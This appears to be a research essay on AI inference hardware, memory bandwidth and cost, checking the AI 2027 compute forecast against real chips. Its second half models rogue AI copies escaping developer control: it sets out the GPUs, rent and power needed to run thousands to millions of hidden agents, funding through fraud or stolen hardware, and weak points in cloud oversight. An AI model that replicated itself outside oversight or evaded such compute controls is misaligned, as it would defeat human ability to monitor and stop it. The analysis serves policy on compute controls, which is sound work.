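No single chip matches the imagined one, but NVIDIA's Rubin rack exceeds it in both memory capacity (20.7 TB) and bandwidth (1,400 TB/s). The rack also has more than six times the chip's arithmetic speed, so fewer racks than imagined chips fit in the forecast's 6% of the company's compute, which Dean measures by arithmetic speed in H100-equivalents. Dean assumes that the new chip has twice the H100's bandwidth per unit of arithmetic, but Rubin has only about 0.6 times the H100's, counting arithmetic at 8 bits. The same 6% therefore amounts to about 630 Rubin racks, with less than a third of the total bandwidth Dean expected.

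Those racks could run about 120,000 copies of a model with 5 TB of weights and 20,000-token contexts at 35 tokens a second, by the author's calculation with Epoch AI's corrections. With speculative decoding, memory capacity becomes the limit and the number rises to about 390,000. So real hardware could run about as many copies as Dean forecasts, but at about a seventh of the speed. The older GB200 rack could not run the model at 35 tokens a second without speculative decoding, because it can read only 4.1 TB in the time available and the weights alone are 5 TB.

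Dean's prediction that AI companies would design their own inference chips came true early. In June 2026, OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, which went from design to production in nine months with help from OpenAI's own models. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026) describes it as reticle-sized, or about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The H100 is close to that size, so the chip in the forecast has about 60 times Jalapeño's area. *Hot Chips 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Jalapeño improves on Blackwell in efficiency and throughput.

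Models have grown more slowly than Dean expected. Nesov (2026) estimates in *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* that the largest models of 2026 have about 10 trillion total parameters, with only 1.3 trillion of them active. They would use as much memory as Dean's model but need about an eighth of the arithmetic per token. Nesov infers these sizes from the power of data centers and from scaling laws, since the companies do not publish them.

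The forecast of total computing power has held up well so far. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the total at around 20 million in May 2026. Dean expected the leading company to have an average of 1 million during 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI went from 384,000 to 1.74 million over the year, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million for the later figure. Growth at a constant rate between those two figures gives an average of about 900,000.

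It is less certain that the leader will have the 7 million that Dean expected for early 2027. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, and another quadrupling would bring it to 7 million by the end of 2026. But Nesov expects OpenAI's power capacity only to double, from 2 to about 4 gigawatts. If the added chips are as efficient as the GB200, OpenAI would then have about 4 million.

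| | Dean's forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| One inference unit | 17.8 TB, 720 TB/s (2027) | Rubin rack: 20.7 TB, 1,400 TB/s |
| NVIDIA's leading GPU | 768 GB, 19.2 TB/s (2027) | Rubin: 288 GB, 19.2 TB/s |
| Active parameters | 10 trillion (early 2027) | about 1.3 trillion |
| World AI compute | 18 million H100s (end of 2025) | about 20 million (May 2026) |
| Growth of HBM output | 1.65× a year | 1.5 to 1.6× expected for 2027 |

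Chips reached the bandwidth in the second row a year early, but their memory capacity is less than half of what Dean expected. NVIDIA has been considering even less memory for Rubin Ultra because HBM is scarce.

### How the forecasters have revised the scenario

The AI Futures Project has changed its views on timing several times since April 2025, but it lists no new forecast of the number of AI copies among its posts up to October 2026.

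The largest revision came in December 2025, when AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the expected arrival of a "superhuman coder" from January 2027 to December 2031, using forecaster Eli Lifland's parameter estimates. About two of the five years came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before that milestone, partly because the old model had left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Another year came from treating compute for experiments as an input to progress, where the old model had counted only labour. A further year came from slower expected growth in compute and staff.

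AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded in February that progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. Compute was mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest training run, which the forecasters thought had probably not grown much beyond GPT-4.5's. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

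By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70 to 90% of the scenario's. They also proposed a simple way to extrapolate. They define uplift as the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and full automation at an uplift of 20:

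5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months, or about May 2028

The forecast date depends heavily on how much AI speeds up work today, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in an April survey, and starting from that figure would bring the date forward to September 2027. METR's study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 would delay the date to 2030.

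### Why a research speed-up would be dangerous

The fear behind the scenario is that AIs will speed up AI research, producing better AIs that speed it up further, until the developer has a system far beyond human ability before anyone knows whether it is safe. In Dean's forecast, only 3% of the compute for internal work goes to alignment, which means making AIs do what people intend.

People could not follow such research closely. In early 2027, the AIs in the forecast write 69 million tokens a second. If a company's 1,000 employees did nothing but read, at ten words a second each, they could read about 0.02% of that output. With a tenth as many copies, they could read about 0.2%, so even then they would need AI monitors to help review the work.

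In AI 2027's forecast, nearly all of the research speed-up comes from each copy becoming a better researcher rather than from running more copies. From the first quarter to the last, the tokens written per second rise less than fourfold, while the research multiplier rises 500-fold. Memory limits could prevent this speed-up only if they kept the company from developing those better researchers.

### The case for more copies

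Much of AI research is engineering that can be done in parallel, such as writing training code, finding bugs and running variations on an experiment. The AI Futures Project's definition of a superhuman coder reflects this. Such an AI would do as much as 30 copies of every coder at an AI company, each as good as the company's best coder and working 30 times as fast.

Under that definition, a company with 1,000 coders would need 30,000 fast copies, a tenth of Dean's 300,000. Dean's hardware could run 30,000 copies with 200,000-token contexts, although at 18 times human speed rather than 30. The milestone therefore leaves considerable room for longer contexts.

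There is still little public evidence that more agents do better work. In DeepSeek's tests, agent teams beat single agents given the same time, which suggests that parallel agents can save time on programming projects. The tests provide little evidence about groups of 300,000 agents, or about tasks where nobody knows in advance what to build.

The cost would not stop a company from trying to run hundreds of thousands of automated researchers. One commenter on Nesov's post notes that Anthropic spent about $22 an hour on each automated researcher in an alignment experiment. At that rate, one working around the clock would cost about $193,000 a year, well below the $350,000 to $800,000 the commenter gives for a human researcher at Anthropic. Running 300,000 of them would cost $58 billion a year, but a developer pays for its own hardware, not the API price.

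Dean expects each additional copy to contribute less, so the share of compute for AI researchers stays at 6% throughout 2027, even though the company could easily allocate more. Any increase would add to a surplus of research labour and take chips away from experiments.

### The case for faster copies

Extra speed helps most with work that has to happen in order, such as redesigning a training system step by step. Faster researchers can also build better tools sooner and use them in all later work. Dean expects companies to value the number of copies and their speed about equally in 2027, and to favor speed from 2028, when extra copies add less and faster hardware becomes available.

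But waiting for tools limits the gain from generating tokens faster. At 230 tokens a second, an agent's turn with AgentX's median answer length and pause takes 5.8 seconds, 3.8 of which are spent waiting for the tool. Raising the speed to 430 tokens a second, as Dean forecasts for the end of 2027, shortens the turn by less than a second. In AI research, the tool is often a training run that lasts hours or weeks.

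When AI researchers find a better way to train models, they also have to wait until the company has trained a new model with it before they benefit. Lifland and colleagues had left this delay out of their earlier forecasting models, and adding it made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead suspects there are other unavoidable delays nobody has thought of, and gives a 25% chance that such delays would make the step from automated coding to expert-level AI take at least six months.

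### The case for compute as the limit

An idea for improving a model is of little use until someone tests it, and a convincing test may need thousands of chips. If so, a company's 300,000 AI researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. AI Futures Project expects improvements in coding to matter less as a company runs short of compute for experiments.

Dean's figures suggest that AI researchers could have far less compute for experiments than OpenAI's employees had in 2024. OpenAI used about 10,000 H100s for research experiments that year, or ten per employee if it had 1,000 employees. In early 2027, the company in the forecast has about 980,000 H100-equivalents for experiments and 300,000 AI researchers, or 3.3 per researcher. The AI researchers think 18 times as fast as people, so the compute for each hour's worth of human thought is about a fiftieth of what it was in 2024.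 The ratio barely improves over 2027, even though the share of compute used for experiments rises from 14% to 35%.

Experiments may already use more compute than Dean assumed. In Dean's breakdown for 2024, training runs use 40% of the company's compute and experiments use 4%. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* suggests that experiments use a larger share relative to training, although Dean's training category includes more than the final runs. The difference between the speed-ups in coding and research also suggests that experiments use more compute. Around the time of the February grading, Anthropic's technical staff reported a median twofold speed-up in coding. AI Futures Project inferred that research as a whole had sped up much less, because faster coding doesn't provide more chips.

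The main reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. They have more of what the forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing promising directions, designing informative tests and learning more from the results. Lifland estimates that a top researcher gets four times as much value from each experiment as a median one. If AIs matched the top researchers, a company whose researchers are mostly closer to the median could progress several times as fast on the same chips, and AIs with better taste than any person might speed it up further. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in taste on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland adds that a company with plenty of labour could move to research that needs less compute.

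Better research taste alone may not be enough to produce the runaway loop in *AI 2027*. If AIs did all the research and only their taste improved, with no added compute or better coding, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last in the median case of the December 2025 model. The doublings came faster and faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they accelerated at least as much as in *AI 2027*.

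Of the three limits, compute for experiments has the best support, though the evidence is indirect because no company has published a test with many thousands of AI researchers. If it is the main limit, memory matters less to this threat than the tables above suggest. If long contexts cut the number of AI researchers in early 2027 from 300,000 to 30,000, each would have 33 H100-equivalents for experiments instead of 3.3, and the company would mostly lose work that had been waiting for chips. It could also move some hardware from running copies to running experiments. A model with better judgement about which experiments to run would help the company more than a larger HBM supply.

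## Copies running outside their developer's control

In one threat model, copies of a model run on rented or stolen machines outside their developer's control and earn the money to pay for more, whereas the AI researchers in Dean's forecast work for the company that owns the chips. METR analysed this threat, known as rogue or autonomous replication, in 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which cites that analysis, defines autonomous replication as the ability of AI systems to copy themselves, spread across computing infrastructure and adapt to obstacles without human help. Monitoring API calls or switching off a server would no longer stop such a system, because no single company could reach all the copies.

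According to the same 2025 review, models had many of the skills needed for replication but could not reliably set up working copies of themselves. GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks of about two hours, while replication was thought to require completing tasks that take weeks. Models have improved a great deal since then. As lack of skill becomes less of an obstacle, the cost and availability of hardware matter more.

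The 2025 scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* branches off from the AI Futures Project's scenario in mid-2026, when someone releases a sufficiently capable open model. By November 2026, about 100,000 rogue instances are running, 70% of them only to make money and 3% with destructive goals. By early 2027 there are about a million. November 2026 has passed with no public sign of a rogue population anywhere near 100,000, but the numbers are useful for estimating how much hardware such a population would need.

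### Why a small operator pays more

Erdil (2023), in *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, explains why running a large model privately is so expensive. The example is a dense model with 1.6 trillion 8-bit weights on 20 H100s, the fewest that can hold it. To write one token for one user, the chips need about 0.05 milliseconds of arithmetic, but they need 27 milliseconds to read the weights:

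memory time = 1.6 TB ÷ 60 TB/s ≈ 27 ms

share of arithmetic speed in use = 0.05 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.2%

With 100 users in the batch, the share rises to about 20%. Someone who wants the model to themselves at a reasonable speed might therefore pay a thousand times as much per token as a big provider's customers. If each person uses a service for ten minutes a day, it needs about 144,000 users to keep 1,000 online at once, and might need close to a million to be reliable. Erdil suggested that the market for running AI could end up with a few large companies unless engineers find a cheap way to correct the imbalance between arithmetic and memory.

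A thousand-fold penalty for running one instance alone is on the high side, even for a dense model. By the batch-size formula, an H100 must run about 300 instances at once before its arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, so the penalty is at most about 300-fold.

Unlike a hobbyist, a few hundred rogue copies on the same hardware can fill a batch without any customers, because they can work around the clock. They lose this advantage if they are scattered across separate sites, because each site needs its own full set of weights.

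### Small batches on a mixture of experts

Most of today's large open models are mixtures of experts. They need larger batches than dense models, which puts a small operator further from full efficiency, but a small batch reads only some of the experts. Kimi K2.6 uses 3.2% of its weights for each token. Assuming random, even choices of experts as before, a batch of B agents reads this share in one step:

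share read = 1 − (1 − 0.032)^B

The table applies this to the model's 500 GB of weights and adds 4.5 GB per agent for a 128,000-token cache. These are the author's calculations.

| Agents in the batch | Share of weights read | Weights read per agent | Weights and cache read per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 GB | 21 GB |
| 10 | 28% | 14 GB | 18 GB |
| 31 | 64% | 10 GB | 15 GB |
| 100 | 96% | 4.8 GB | 9 GB |
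| 800 | 100% | 0.6 GB | 5 GB |

An agent running alone requires only four times as much reading as one in a batch of 800. With a dense model of the same size, it would require about a hundred times as much. The table is also consistent with Epoch AI's remark that batches of fewer than about 100 users do not need every expert.

The lone agent still has to rent enough memory for all 500 GB, since any expert may be needed for the next token. With Epoch AI's corrections, it could write about 133 tokens a second on a server with eight H100s. The fixed delay takes up two-thirds of each step.

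Fast GPUs generally serve a single stream inefficiently. In tests of a 7-billion-parameter model with one stream and a short context, an H100 reached 27% of the speed its memory bandwidth should allow, while the much slower L4 reached about 81%. Part of the loss on the H100 came from the time software takes to start each operation, which matters more when reading from memory is quick. A small operator who rents the fastest chips to serve one stream therefore gets less speed than their specifications indicate.

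In SemiAnalysis's benchmarks of Kimi, serving only a few users raised the cost per token by much less than a thousandfold. Each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. On B200 GPUs, a million tokens cost $0.128 with about 204 simultaneous users, $0.301 with 45 and $0.772 with two. On a GB200 rack with about 1,200 users, they cost $0.058. Each token cost 6 times as much with two users as with 204, and 13 times as much as on the GB200 rack.

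These ratios overstate the penalty for small batches, because the two users each received 141 tokens a second, while users in the larger groups received only 64. But prefill is efficient even for a single user, so the long prompts in this test hide some of decode's inefficiency. SemiAnalysis warns that its costs for systems with separate prefill and decode chips cannot be compared directly with the others. In a separate ranking at 50 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* lists costs of $0.14 on B200s and $0.11 on the GB200 rack, a much narrower gap.

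### Kimi K2.6 on one server

The smallest common server that can hold Kimi K2.6 has eight H100s with 80 GB each:

room for caches = 640 GB − 500 GB = 140 GB

agents that fit = 140 GB ÷ 4.5 GB ≈ 31

This is an upper limit. The 500 GB figure is based on 4 bits for every weight, but real model files usually store some weights at higher precision. The serving software also needs memory. If the extra precision and the software together took another 50 GB, only 20 agents would fit.

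At 30% of its stated bandwidth, the server can read about 8 TB a second. With one token per pass, it could run about 10 agents at 35 tokens a second, or all 31 at about 16. With speculative decoding and three tokens per pass, it could just run all 31 at 35 tokens a second:

step time = 640 GB ÷ 8.04 TB/s + 5 ms ≈ 85 ms

speed = 3 ÷ 85 ms ≈ 35 tokens per second

Nobody seems to have published a test that would confirm this. SemiAnalysis compares Kimi's performance on the GB200 and the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more memory. However, the comparison has no H200 results at any of the three speeds it lists.

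Larger models need more servers to run even one copy. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.5 TB, which requires three servers with eight H100s each. A model with 10 trillion parameters, Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026, would take up about 5 TB at 4 bits. Anyone who stole such a model would need eight servers, or 64 H100s, to run a single copy, and would have memory left for only a handful of long contexts.

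### A thousand agents and a million

At 31 agents per server, the hardware for larger populations is:

1,000 agents: 33 servers, 264 GPUs

1 million agents: about 32,260 servers, 258,000 GPUs

Rental prices for the H100 vary widely by contract type. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The market price on November 28 was $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The cloud company Nebius has charged $4.50 on demand since October, as TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports. Amazon rents whole eight-GPU servers in prepaid blocks at $47.76 an hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a page updated in October 2026.

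| Price | Per GPU-hour | 1,000 agents, per hour | 1 million agents, per hour | Each agent, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, March | $2.35 | $620 | $606,000 | $0.61 |
| Market price, November | $2.95 | $779 | $761,000 | $0.76 |
| Nebius, on demand | $4.50 | $1,190 | $1.16 million | $1.16 |
| Amazon, prepaid | $5.97 | $1,580 | $1.54 million | $1.54 |

At the November price, a thousand agents would cost $6.8 million a year, which a criminal group or a small company could afford. The 100,000 instances in the scenario would cost about $670 million. A million would cost $6.7 billion, more than almost any organisation could spend without attracting attention. Without speculative decoding, each server would run only 10 agents at 35 tokens a second, and all these costs would roughly triple.

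The hardware would be harder to find than one would expect from its price. SemiAnalysis reports that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU in early 2026 and that existing customers were unwilling to give up what they had. Prices have risen since. A million agents would need 258,000 GPUs, about 1.3% of the world's AI computing power, but large companies already own most of the world's supply or have it under contract. At 700 watts each, the GPUs alone would draw about 180 megawatts.

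### What a large provider pays

A provider with GB200 racks has better hardware and also pays less for it. The next table separates these two advantages. The first three rows use the November market prices, including $9.52 an hour for each Blackwell GPU. The last row uses Pope's figure of $2 an hour, which is close to the cost of $1.70 to $1.90 implied by SemiAnalysis' benchmarks. Every agent runs Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens a second with 128,000 tokens of context. The calculations for three tokens per pass also include the computation needed to read 13 new tokens for each one written, which limits the Blackwell systems before memory does.

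| Hardware | Cost per hour | Agents, one token per pass | Cost of each | Agents, three tokens per pass | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s, rented | $24 | 10 | $2.36 | 31 | $0.76 |
| Eight B200s, rented | $76 | 30 | $2.54 | 130 | $0.59 |
| GB200 rack, rented | $685 | 800 | $0.86 | 1,200 | $0.57 |
| GB200 rack at $2 per GPU | $144 | 800 | $0.18 | 1,200 | $0.12 |

With speculative decoding, renting one old H100 server costs a third more per agent than renting a whole rack, and without it, nearly three times as much. The provider saves even more through cheap hardware, which cuts its costs by almost another factor of five. Overall, an agent on the rented H100s costs 6 to 13 times as much as one run by the provider.

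Erdil's economies of scale are therefore real, but much smaller than a thousandfold for a population that can fill its own servers. A lone copy is at the greatest disadvantage. With the H100 server to itself, it would pay $49 per million output tokens, compared with $6 if it shared the machine with 30 others. Epoch AI lists Moonshot's own price for Kimi's output at $4, with input charged separately.

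Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* gives a much lower cost for running open models on rented GPUs, $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens. It assumes the hardware is always fully used. A small operator with irregular work would not keep it fully used, and long agent contexts would raise the cost further.

### Whether the copies could pay their way

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write that an agent can support itself only if its expected revenue at least covers its total costs for inference, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They find little evidence that agents can yet do this for long. Their one concrete example of income is an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week.

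On a full H100 server, an agent's share of the rent is about $128 a week, so an income of $200 a week would cover it and leave some money for other costs. An agent alone on the server would owe $3,965 a week. The copies would therefore need to start as a group of about 20, each earning $200 a week, or have someone else pay at first. A hundred thousand agents publishing blog posts would also compete for the same advertising money, so the first agent's income is a poor guide to what the last would earn.

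Qu and colleagues also cite a 2025 test in which agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. Current models would probably do much better, but better models do not necessarily make it easier for agents to support themselves, because other people can run those models too.

In an essay discussed in *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues that if one H100 could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, companies would pay more than $250,000 a year to rent it. That is about $28.50 an hour, nearly ten times the November price. At that rent, each of the 31 agents on a server would cost more than $7 an hour. Copies that could earn a skilled worker's wage would bid for chips against companies running equally good copies legally, on cheaper hardware and with customers who trust them. Patel expects these high prices to be temporary, but they would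 come just when copies could first support themselves.

Rogue copies could escape this competition through crime, since income from fraud or extortion doesn't depend on the market wage. They could also avoid paying rent by using stolen hardware. They would still need as much memory, though, and an owner is likely to notice when a server that could earn $24 an hour has no memory left for other work.

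### Smaller models and compressed caches

These numbers are all for Kimi K2.6, and they are very different for a newer design. By the earlier estimate, one server with eight H100s could run about 1,070 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agents with contexts of the same length.

| | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| H100s for 1,000 agents | 264 | 8 |
| Rent for 1,000 agents, per hour | $779 | $24 |
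| H100s for 1 million agents | 258,000 | 7,500 |
| Rent for 1 million agents, per hour | $761,000 | $22,000 |
| Power for 1 million agents, GPUs only | 180 MW | 5 MW |

A million V4.1 Flash agents would cost about $190 million a year. This estimate is untested, and the number of servers needed could be several times higher. Even so, memory would no longer prevent a government or a large criminal organisation from running this many agents.

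The smallest deployments need only one card. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* listed cards with 96 GB of memory at about $1.40 an hour in mid-November. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the small model from Jaiswal and colleagues' tests, takes up about 30 GB at 8 bits and needs just under 5 GB for each agent's 50,000-token context, so about 13 agents would fit on one card for 11 cents an hour each. Such a model is much weaker than Kimi or V4.1 Flash and would struggle to earn enough to cover its rental cost, but someone who wanted to release it for reasons other than profit could pay for the card out of a salary.

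### Chips as a point of control

Companies and governments can limit the size of a hidden population of AI agents more easily than they can eliminate it. A large population needs chips that only a few companies make. Most of these chips are in large data centers, where they draw a lot of power and their users are billed every month. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, governments respond by monitoring computing power and requiring cloud companies to verify their customers. The *Timeline* also says that a nearly human-level model would be too large for the rogue population to exceed a few million instances. The figures for Kimi are consistent with this, since three million agents would need about 770,000 H100s, or roughly 4% of the world's AI computing power.

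These controls depend on cloud companies cooperating, and those companies earn money from every customer. In the scenario, one provider notices several accounts running unusually memory-intensive work and suspects that an AI is behind them. Reporting it would probably mean losing the hardware without compensation, so someone at the company copies the model and sells access to it instead. A rule that compensated providers for reporting would reduce the temptation.

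Restricting sales of new chips would work slowly, because millions of GPUs are already in use. Ornn argues that demand for open models keeps older GPUs economically useful for longer than their usual accounting lifetimes. Old H100s will therefore remain available to rent for years, but they will not become cheap enough for anyone to collect.

Legitimate operators' agents would outnumber the hidden copies at any realistic scale. The Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025 could run about 38 million Kimi K2.6 agents with long contexts, so a million hidden copies would be less than 3% of that number. Caches that use less memory help both sides, but defenders could use their much larger share of the hardware to search for intruders and repair security holes. This would be a serious disadvantage for hidden copies that had to outcompete human institutions.

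Memory limits offer less protection against harms that need few copies. If 3% of the scenario's 100,000 instances had destructive goals, those 3,000 agents would need 97 servers at a total of about $2,300 an hour with Kimi K2.6, or three servers at a total of $71 an hour with V4.1 Flash. A rule requiring checks on customers who rent more than 200 H100s would cover a thousand Kimi agents, which need 264. To cover a thousand V4.1 Flash agents, the threshold would have to be eight GPUs, which would also subject ordinary start-ups and university laboratories to checks.
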